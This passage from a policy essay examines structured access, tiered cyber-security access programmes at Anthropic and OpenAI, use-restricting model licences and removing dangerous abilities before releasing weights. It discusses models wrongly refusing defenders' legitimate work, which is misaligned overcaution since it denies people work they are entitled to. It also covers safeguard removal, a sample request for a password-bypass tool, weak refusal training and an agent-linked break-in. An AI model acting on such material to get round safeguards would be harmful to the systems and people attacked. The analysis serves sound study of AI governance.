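*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which predates the current schemes, proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. This approach needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or refuse customers who want diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining the model to remove those limits or building a copy without them.

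Shevlane argued that a developer can't get the same result by publishing a model with a piece missing. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Leaving out code couldn't limit the chatbot to inoffensive replies, because people without the code couldn't use it at all and people who found a substitute online could use all of it.

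A year later, Meta let vetted researchers download model weights. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It licensed the weights for non-commercial use and approved applicants case by case. On 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down some of the copies and went on approving applications, but anyone could now get the weights without approval. Programmers were soon running the smaller versions on laptops.

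Misjudging one applicant could have been enough for Meta to lose control of the model. Shevlane had pointed out this weakness of shared files the year before.

An approved user of a hosted model can share a password, but the host can close the account. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, but by mid-May at least a few unauthorised people had got access to it, according to a copy of a Verge article. Anthropic could shut such people out once it found them, which Meta could not do.

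The host keeps control of the model but not of what people have already made with it. If an approved tester uses the model to write an exploit, that exploit can leak in the same way as LLaMA's weights.

### One application, from form to revocation

Suppose a twelve-person firm does penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' computer systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The firm uses Claude, but the public versions keep refusing its requests because, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), their safeguards block most cyber work. The firm therefore applies for Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers. (A red team is a group that plays the attacker to test a defence.) Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out the rules the firm has to meet.

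An administrator submits one application for the whole firm, with its legal name, address and business registration number. The administrator also shows a passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.

Next, the firm has to show that it really does this work. One public credential in the firm's own name is enough, such as a testing accreditation or credit for a recent entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known security holes. A firm without such a credential must meet four conditions:

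- it has been registered as a business for at least a year;
- it has public information about its testing services;
- it employs at least two testers with recognised certifications;
- it can supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't do.

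The firm must also attest to its own security, which must include phishing-resistant logins, devices it controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. These requirements guard against theft, since a criminal who steals an honest firm's login can do as much damage as a dishonest firm. However, the published rules don't mention any inspection to check the firm's word.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing reviews. Applicants who qualify for the lower tier, Defense Access, get it while they wait.

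After approval, the firm's administrator switches on the new abilities for a group of up to 75 users, all from the team named in the application. Claude will then help them carry out authorised penetration tests, build offensive tools and develop exploits. Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so the testers get no extra help with biology.

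The firm still can't use Claude for its main business, because this approval covers only work on its own systems. Working for clients requires a second approval, which takes about a week. The firm's staff can then use Claude on a client's behalf, but they may give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. A firm that serves clients without the second approval can be removed from the programme.

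Anthropic retains data from the firm's use of Claude to look for misuse, and by default people review what the automated systems flag. The rules don't specify a retention period. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

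If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". Refused applicants can reapply after seven days. The July rules, in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, also offered a form for appeals. The October rules instead direct refused applicants to reapply, preferably with better evidence.

Anthropic can't use these checks to determine whether a particular attack is legitimate. It knows who the testers are and what they have done before, but a request to break into a client's server looks much like a request to break into a stranger's. The scheme relies on the firm's reputation, the threat of losing access, and the logs.

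### What the programmes unlock

The October programme absorbed Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the project was expanding to about that number by the summer.

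Anthropic kept the group small because it didn't think its safeguards were strong and precise enough to release such a model widely. When it announced the expansion, it wrote that, to its knowledge, no other developer had good enough safeguards either. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocks dual-use cyber work, which could serve either defence or attack.

OpenAI reorganised its own scheme, Daybreak, in August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for specialised security work and to refuse such work less often.

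OpenAI described a similar arrangement for biology in its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025. Its Life Science Research Special Access Program was for researchers at established institutions working in fields such as biodefence. OpenAI would consider each applicant's affiliation, safety controls and planned research, then relax some filters on dual-use biology while still withholding help with weapons.

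| Programme | Who qualifies | What stays blocked | Data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Organisations Anthropic selected because they build or maintain critical software | No list in the launch announcement | No terms in the launch announcement |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Penetration testing, exploit development and the acts prohibited in every tier | Required, with some exemptions |
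| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Testing firms, in-house red teams and government red teams, but no individuals | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems and the acts prohibited in every tier | Required, with some exemptions |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight systems | The acts prohibited in every tier, such as extortion and physical damage | Required, with some exemptions |
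| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Whatever the model itself still refuses, including most advanced attack work | OpenAI monitors use, but its announcement gives no retention terms |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations whose authorised work includes advanced research or attack testing | Work outside the approved uses | As for Blue |
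| OpenAI: life sciences, 2025 | Researchers at established institutions | Help with biological weapons | No separate terms in the system card |

Anthropic tested its tiers on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, with Claude Opus 5.5 attempting each five times. With the public safeguards on, the model never got past the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards stopped 46 of the 50 attempts at some point and the other four succeeded (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*). Under Red Team Access, the safeguards stopped none and 34 attempts succeeded, the same success rate as with no safeguards (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

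Defense Access therefore holds back most but not all of the model's attacking ability. Red Team Access held back nothing that this test measured, so if Anthropic approves the wrong firm, the safeguards will stop only the acts that Red Team Access still blocks.

OpenAI's tiers are further apart. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attack work, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with public access and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol's training still made it refuse. OpenAI intends Blue for ordinary defence, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents, which the test didn't cover.

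One of the requests OpenAI published is for a tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Either a security tester or a thief might want such a tool, and nothing in the request shows which of them sent it.

The more permissive cyber model does worse than Sol on some tasks. According to OpenAI's announcement, Sol was better at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because the cyber model sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol also did best on the standard version of one hard exploit test. Some defenders may therefore lose little by staying in the lower tier. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the cyber model beat OpenAI's other models at every task, which contradicts the announcement.

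Tiered access is riskier in biology than in software. A software company can fix a security hole and send customers an update that stops the exploit from working on machines that install it, but there's no such update for people exposed to a new virus. However, somebody who wants to build a pathogen may have to order DNA, and Shevlane points out that laboratories that make DNA to order can screen those orders. This adds a check, beyond vetting the model's users, that software attacks don't face.

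### Holes found and holes fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story. More than 33,000 had received a critical or high rating. The total comes from a survey of only some of the partners, so Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. But fewer than half of those partners disclosed how many vulnerabilities they had patched, Todd notes, so outsiders can't tell how much safer their software became.

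There are better records for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to the results. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
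| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The findings didn't all go through the same stages. Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported findings, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, so some of those may be false alarms. Some of the confirmed findings were bugs that someone had already reported, and maintainers may never fix others because attackers couldn't easily reach them.

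Even so, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported findings, and up to about 4,100 confirmed findings hadn't reached them. Anthropic says that human checking is the slowest step and that it has held back real bugs for lack of capacity. A private company therefore holds a growing list of unpatched vulnerabilities in software that much of the world uses, and that list would be very valuable to anyone who stole it.

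In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project and found further problems. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high severity, but maintainers who rated the same findings gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. In 18 cases, someone had patched the vulnerability before Anthropic reported it.

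VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in showing that finding them isn't enough. But Garrity used Anthropic's own figures and praises AI as a tool for finding bugs. Part of the lag is due to an industry convention, which Anthropic describes as waiting 90 days after discovery before publishing a vulnerability, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. This explains why many details are still secret, but it doesn't explain why two of Anthropic's totals disagree.

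The backlog has grown since then. In the roughly two months between Garrity's check and 2 November, Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 more possible vulnerabilities, while the number patched rose from 421 to 629. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch everything already reported to them. The pace may improve, and some reports will turn out to be wrong or unimportant, but Mythos Preview's head start over open-weight models lasted only months.

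Slow repairs matter less if attackers don't exploit the vulnerabilities. Todd cites a September analysis in which Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic or Glasswing. This doesn't show that giving defenders access stopped attacks, because VulnCheck found a similar exploitation rate for vulnerabilities generally.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier), the security writer Bruce Schneier makes the more basic complaint that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust results whose details it won't release. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right about Mythos, restricting it did little to keep attackers from finding vulnerabilities. The restriction could still have slowed them in turning vulnerabilities into attacks, which is where Epoch AI found the big improvement.

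On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and it began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. More scanning will help only if the projects also get people or tools to fix the flaws the scans find.

### Wrongful refusals, delays and misuse

Cyber defenders have complained for months that models refuse legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval hasn't always solved the problem. OpenAI's previous cyber model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and researchers with permission to use it complained of persistent refusals. Anthropic acknowledged in its July rules that it would sometimes decline eligible applicants and might still block approved users' legitimate work.

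Neither company reports in its programme documents how often this happens. Measuring the rate of wrongful rejection would require someone, preferably from outside the company, to re-examine a sample of refused applications. OpenAI's 95.0% is a useful measure of how permissive its model is, but it doesn't count eligible people who never got to use the model.

The waiting times are reasonable for planned work. Anthropic's target for Defense Access is two days, and it sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant in depth. Even two days is too long in an emergency such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, when closed models refused to analyse the attack logs. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Poireault that Daybreak Blue solves this problem, but it does so only for organisations that enrol before an attack. Everyone else would need emergency approval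 or an open-weight model they can run themselves, which is what Hugging Face used.

In their accounts of these programmes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports any approved user misusing the extra abilities. That is mildly encouraging, but the tiers are only a few months old, and the companies review the logs themselves. A careful attacker with approved access would also try to disguise an attack as an ordinary test.

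Giving more organisations access makes a failure more likely even if the vetting stays equally good. Suppose each approved organisation has a one in a thousand chance per year of a rogue employee or stolen account that leads to serious misuse. With 50 independent organisations, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 2,000, it is about 86%. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but 2,000 is the number of organisations and workspaces that had Daybreak access by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

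A larger programme might still be worthwhile, because 2,000 organisations can repair far more software than 50, and the host can close a compromised account. But the host has to notice the compromise first, so a larger programme needs better monitoring as well as more reviewers. Both companies are tightening their security rules. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September, and Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even for Defense Access from 15 December.

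Verifying users does not prevent a model from causing harm without being asked. OpenAI lists misalignment alongside misuse as a risk of reducing safeguards, and the Hugging Face break-in began in one of OpenAI's test environments. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated systems, away from the open internet, and to specify what the model may access. Goller also says that the controls that contain a misbehaving agent have to be in the customer's own network.

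### Who judges the applicants

These schemes give AI companies a great deal of power over other people's work. Anthropic decides whether a researcher's purpose is legitimate, what evidence counts and when to withdraw access. It also decides which security companies may build products on its restricted models, although it sells a code-scanning product of its own. Even if Anthropic decides fairly, a rejected competitor has little reason to believe so.

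Defense Access is open to volunteers who maintain open-source software and to small hospitals and utilities, a much broader group than Glasswing's original list. Access is harder to get for people who test systems by attacking them. Anthropic bars individuals from Red Team Access, however skilled, and a new testing firm with no public credentials must wait until it has been registered for a year. OpenAI accepts individuals in both its tiers, so tiered access does not require Anthropic's ban. However, a lone tester is harder to supervise and has no employer to run background checks or control devices.

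Money can help with some of this. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks, and aims for them to use it within six months. It also has a training pilot for state and local defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for open-source security.

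The same announcement describes a way to help people without vetting each of them for full access. Customers of some security products can have Mythos 5 scan code they own and receive a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes, but they can't give the model instructions. This is a stricter form of structured access, since users get only a particular kind of output. It suits a hospital that wants its software fixed. However, an attacker who obtained a list of unpatched vulnerabilities could still exploit them. The method also doesn't help researchers who need to ask the model unexpected questions.

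Foreign applicants face other obstacles. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, whose order took Anthropic's strongest models offline in June. A European grid operator would need that government's cooperation to get this tier, though most operators would need only Defense Access. All eleven of Glasswing's named outside partners were American, but it later admitted organisations overseas. OpenAI's subsidies also start in the United States.

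The tiers suit outside auditors least of all, because none is designed for people who want to test Claude itself rather than use it to test other systems. An auditor might need to provoke the behaviour that gets an account closed. For example, the image-generation company Midjourney banned the film concept artist Reid Southen after he showed that its software could reproduce scenes from copyrighted films.

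In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test a company's model in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting what they find and protecting users' privacy. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. There is a precedent in computer security, where the US Justice Department told its prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith researchers under the main federal law against hacking.

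A safe harbour would help auditors who can already test the model, but it wouldn't give anyone Red Team Access, extra computing credits or a view of the model's internals. It also needs a workable definition of good faith, because criminals whose accounts have been closed will claim to be researchers. If the company alone applies the definition, it can still silence critics by deciding they broke the rules.

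Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that companies let trusted outsiders, such as universities, decide which researchers get protected accounts, and that companies give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Shevlane had also argued that, under structured access, other organisations could make the decisions instead of developers, or governments could regulate them. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually be the best place for such security work.

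An outside body would have trouble managing verified users' access alone. It could check a researcher's record as well as Anthropic can, and would have less reason to favour customers or exclude critics. But it wouldn't see the logs, and waiting for a committee to act would be dangerous if an approved account were attacking a hospital. A sensible division would let the outside body admit researchers and hear appeals, while the company watches for misuse and can suspend an account immediately. After a suspension, the company would have to show the body its evidence within a few days or restore the account.

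This would cost money, and a body controlled by one government would be little help to researchers whom that government distrusts. Companies could start more cheaply by publishing how many people apply to each tier, by country and type of organisation, how many they refuse and why, and how often they reverse a decision. They already collect most of this information when people apply.

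## Licences that forbid some uses

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer cut off a user's access, but it can attach legal terms to the download. A use-restricting licence lets people copy and modify the model but forbids certain uses, and some licences also exclude certain users. The method comes from software, where copying a protected work requires the owner's permission and the owner can set conditions on it.

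Danish Contractor and colleagues argued for licences that forbid some uses of AI in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020). They wanted developers to choose limits that a court could enforce, unlike the ethical guidelines common in the field. The best-known results are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, one of which covers BLOOM.

### How the BLOOM licence works

The licence for BLOOM, a model built by the volunteer project BigScience (2022), begins by allowing anyone to copy, modify and redistribute the model anywhere, permanently and free of charge, subject to the licence's terms.

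An attachment then lists thirteen forbidden uses. Some, such as exploiting children, are crimes almost everywhere. Others are legal in many places, such as having BLOOM give medical advice, predict whether someone will commit a crime, or make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Users also may not publish BLOOM's text without stating that a machine wrote it.

The restrictions still apply when someone modifies or shares the model. Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM for customer service and sells the result. It may write its own licence for the new model, but that licence must include BigScience's restrictions as an enforceable term, and each customer must get a copy of the original licence. The same requirements apply if the company only hosts the model. The restrictions also cover a new model trained on BLOOM's outputs to imitate it, because the licence counts that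 model as a derivative.

The remedies are the weakest part. BigScience reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it can't do this to weights on somebody else's computer. It could go to court, though it isn't clear who could sue whom. The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, examined a closely related licence and imagined that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass Mitchell. Mitchell couldn't tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether BigScience could sue the company for failing to enforce the terms.

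BigCode, a project that builds models for programming, made one improvement by writing a licence that grants permission only on condition that users comply with the restrictions. Someone who breaks an ordinary contractual promise usually owes compensation for the loss, but a developer loses little money when a stranger uses the model to harass somebody. Someone who breaks a condition may have no permission to copy the model at all, in which case the owner can sue for copyright infringement and seek stronger remedies.

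### BLOOM, Llama and MIT compared

The MIT licence is at the permissive end and lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction". Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) repeats that wording and adds a condition. Meta's terms for Llama 4 are in two documents, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025).

| | BLOOM's RAIL licence | Llama 4 licence | MIT licence |
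|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Thirteen, including medical advice, crime prediction and undisclosed machine-written text | A longer list, including military uses, espionage, malware and the operation of critical infrastructure | None |
| Excluded users | None | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, unless Meta agrees; for multimodal models, people and companies based in the EU | None |
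| Duties when sharing | Bind the next user to the same restrictions | Supply the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start the name of any derived model with "Llama" | Keep the copyright notice and the licence text |
| Remedy for misuse | A reserved right to restrict use | Meta may end the licence, after which the user must delete the model | No use restriction to enforce |

Apache 2.0, the other common permissive licence, adds a patent licence and requires people to mark the files they change, but it doesn't restrict use either.

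The two restrictive licences reflect different worries. BLOOM's licence has no military clause, so an army could use the model for logistics without breaking a specific ban. The licence forbids even a doctor from using the model to give medical advice, whereas Meta forbids only the unlicensed practice of medicine. Meta's policy, read literally, would stop a water company from running its pumps with Llama. It also forbids removing the model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers who do so to test them.

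Meta's limit on large companies applies only to those that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out, so it excludes Meta's established rivals but not a start-up that grows to that size later. Meta attributed the licence's European exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, The Decoder reported. A Berlin company got no right to fine-tune the multimodal Llama 4 models, but people there could use a product that an American company had built on them.

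### From RAILs to revenue limits

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted the licences on Hugging Face in January 2024 (*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, 2024). Of 174,163 repositories with a licence, 38.1% used Apache, 24.0% a RAIL (up from 1% in September 2022) and 17.5% MIT. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence.

This growth came partly from modified versions of Stable Diffusion. The original model had a RAIL, and anyone who published a modified version had to keep its restrictions, whether or not they agreed with them. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licences by the number of downloads instead of repositories, RAILs dropped from second place to fourth.

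McDuff and colleagues also sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences forbade discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they differed on medicine and the military. Four developers the researchers interviewed had wanted to share their work but worried about its uses, and one said that licensing was "not our expertise". The researchers proposed a tool that would generate a licence from a standard core plus optional restrictions for particular fields.

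By May 2026, RAILs had fallen behind MIT. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) scanned about 2.9 million models and found that Apache was the most common licence, followed by MIT and then the open versions of RAIL. Apache had about two and a half times as many models as MIT. Nearly 70% of the models scanned had no licence, and more than two thirds of the rest used one approved by the Open Source Initiative.

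Many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have no use restrictions. Onyx (2026), a software company that ranks open models, lists GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash under MIT, and Tencent's Hy3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B under Apache 2.0. Keenable's *Nine post-January 2026 open-weight models clear a strict permissive-license test* lists nine models with more than 30 billion parameters under one of those two licences. Google released a small model under its own Gemma licence in September 2025, but Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0, according to Build Fast with AI (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence without adding a ban on hacking, though hacking is still a crime.

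Competition probably explains some of this. The programmer Willison (2026), who tracks what he calls "janky" licences, wrote in April 2025 that Llama's terms had become a liability because developers could choose good models without such terms. The newer restrictions he quotes depend on a company's size or business. *Is the Era of Commercial-Ready Chinese Open-Source LLMs Ending*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, describes a broader commercial ban from the Chinese developer MiniMax.

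| Model | Condition |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months |
| Mistral's Devstral 2 | Companies with monthly revenue above $20 million get no rights under the licence |
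| MiniMax M2.7 | Commercial use requires written permission |

These terms protect the developer's income. A fraudster with modest earnings could use Kimi K3 without breaking any of the conditions in the table.

### The quarrel over "open source"

The Open Source Definition, the 1998 standard for software licences, bars discrimination against persons or groups in its fifth criterion and against fields of endeavour, such as business or genetic research, in its sixth. BLOOM's ban on medical advice breaks the sixth. Llama's licence breaks both, because it also excludes some companies and Europeans. Moonshot's and Mistral's revenue limits also conflict with the definition, and RedMonk says their "modified MIT" licences are neither MIT nor open source. The open-source label can matter in law too, because the EU's AI Act gives some exemptions only to models under free and open-source licences.

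The ethical-source movement rejects the idea that a licence should be neutral about use. Its best-known licence is the Hippocratic License of 2019, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote to forbid uses that violate human rights. Ehmke founded the Organization for Ethical Source the following year, on the principle that software freedom must serve human freedom. The Open Source Initiative said the Hippocratic License was not open source, and Bruce Perens, who drafted the Open Source Definition, argued that the licence couldn't work.

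Supporters of restrictions say that developers who can foresee a harm shouldn't have to permit it. McDuff and colleagues add that small AI research teams can't afford custom legal agreements, so they often have to choose between publishing without restrictions and not publishing at all. A standard RAIL gives them a third option. If a team would otherwise have kept its model private, the restricted release makes more research possible, even if purists object to the terms. Communities that hold recordings of their languages have written licences for similar reasons.

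Defenders of the Open Source Definition can also point to practical problems. A product may combine dozens of components, and if each component's licence forbids different uses, the company has to comply with all of them. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that a project combining several RAIL-licensed parts would probably have to follow the strictest terms. They also warn that code under the GPL, a major free software licence, may prevent a developer from using an OpenRAIL licence. Small changes to familiar licences cause problems too. After Moonshot published Kimi K2, Duan (2025) asked in *A new kind of badgeware license* whether a developer who cleaned a dataset with Kimi and then trained another model on it would have to display Kimi's name.

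People also disagree about which uses are harmful. BLOOM's first restriction forbids any use that breaks an applicable law, so a dissident who uses BLOOM to write leaflets against a government that bans criticism breaks the licence as well as the law. The duty to disclose machine-written text has also restricted legitimate work. When yjernite invited comments for BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher in linguistic steganography objected to this duty. The field studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which is hard to do if the text must be labelled as machine-written.

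The Open Source Initiative is right that a model should not be called "open source" if its licence restricts how it can be used. The term is useful because people who see it know they can use the work without checking whether its author approves of their purpose, and they lose that assurance if the term also covers restrictive licences. But a developer can accept this, call its model "open-weight" and still want restrictions. These are worth the inconvenience only if they change how people use the model.

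### Llama and China's military

Meta's ban on military use did not stop researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army from building a chatbot on Llama 2 13B. In June 2024, six researchers from three institutions described the chatbot, ChatBIT, which they had built to process intelligence and inform operational decisions. Two of the institutions belonged to the army's leading research body, the Academy of Military Science, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024). The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that ChatBIT was trained on 100,000 military conversation records.

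Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited military use, and Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized", BTW Media reported. But Meta had few ways to enforce the ban. It could end the researchers' licence and demand that they delete the model, but it couldn't check whether they had. An American court judgment would have had little force over a Chinese military institute. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, concluded in 2025 that enforcing such bans remains a challenge. *Beyond the Binary* uses the case as evidence that technical access to weights matters more than legal restrictions.

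It's less clear how much ChatBIT helped the army. Cheung (2024) writes in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that the model did well in demonstrations and beat comparable models, but BTW Media notes that details of any practical deployment were undisclosed. A similar team today would have little need for Llama because it could use Chinese open-weight models.

Days after the Reuters report, Meta offered Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin. TechRadar called this a significant change from the published policy. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the licence still prohibited military applications, and Meta kept the prohibition for Llama 4. In practice, Meta decides which militaries may lawfully use its models. Lockheed Martin had good reason to get Meta's permission first, but the Chinese researchers used Llama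 without it.

### Whether copyright protects weights

A copyright licence works only if the developer owns a copyright, and it is doubtful that developers own one in a model's weights. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues described the application of copyright to AI systems as uncertain, and much of the litigation they discussed was about training data.

The argument against copyright protection for model weights is that copyright covers what people create. Engineers write the training code and choose the data, but an automatic procedure sets the weights, and nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.013. The cost of training isn't enough to earn protection under American copyright law. The argument for protection is that weights resemble compiled software, which a machine also produces and which copyright does protect. But compiled software is a translation of code that a programmer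 wrote, and it is harder to identify any human expression that the weights translate. A developer might have a better claim based on its choice of training data, or on the separate right that European law gives to some makers of databases, though weights don't look much like a database.

If copyright covers the weights, the owner can object to anyone copying them without permission, even someone who never saw the licence. Otherwise the developer must rely mainly on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. Trade secret law is little help once anyone can download the weights.

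Meta's licence relies on more than copyright. It grants permission under Meta's "intellectual property or other rights", and anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model agrees to the terms. A court might enforce those terms against a company that clicked "I Accept", but enforcing them would be harder against someone who never received them, for example because they got the files from a file-sharing site.

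This problem gets worse when a developer who is required to pass on the licence terms carelessly fails to do so. RedMonk found that some developers had trained models using Llama and labelled them as Apache-licensed, which Meta's terms don't allow. People who download such a model have no obvious reason to suspect that Meta's restrictions apply. Meta can still act against them if it has a copyright, but its claim is much weaker under contract law alone.

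### Whom a licence can deter

Licences do influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. SK Telecom, a Korean company, summarises the restrictions for its employees in its *BigScience RAIL Guide* and asks them to consult its open-source office before building a service on a language model. Databricks, a cloud company, lists the Llama licences in its *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* and makes customers responsible for complying with them.

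Publicity can also enforce licence terms without a lawsuit. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing what it was built on. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and that Cursor confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. The discovery raised questions about licensing and attribution. Moonshot then said, in a statement Willison reproduced, that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI, so the episode doesn't establish a breach. It does show how quickly outsiders can put pressure on a company that sells a public product.

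A criminal who runs a model at home faces no such pressure. Someone willing to risk prison for fraud is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract. Anonymous harassers are hard to identify, and a foreign military can ignore the courts.

Licences have more effect when people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, because the company can cut off customers who break the terms. This could stop someone who doesn't know how to run the model themselves, though a host that ignores the terms may attract the customers that others turn away.

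Broad restrictions therefore fall mainly on people who intend to obey them. A hospital's lawyers may reject BLOOM for a tool that doctors would supervise, while someone selling fake cures online uses it anyway. Careful drafting can reduce the burden on legitimate users. Some of the medical restrictions that McDuff and colleagues collected make exceptions for professional oversight or supervised internal research, but BLOOM's licence does not.

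## Removing dangerous abilities before publishing weights

A model can still help with a use that its licence forbids, so some developers try to remove dangerous abilities before they publish the weights. Ideally, the published model would still be good at cell biology and most of medicine but of little help to someone who wanted to make a biological weapon.

The removal has to leave the model's other abilities intact, and it has to last. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so researchers measure how much computing time, data and skill it takes to restore the dangerous ability. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if restoring the ability takes a lot of these resources. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests provides little tamper resistance, as GLM-5.3's testers found.

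### Three ways to remove an ability

In filtering, the developer deletes documents about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns what they contained and an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning. However, a developer that discovers a danger after the main training run has to pay for another one, which is very expensive.

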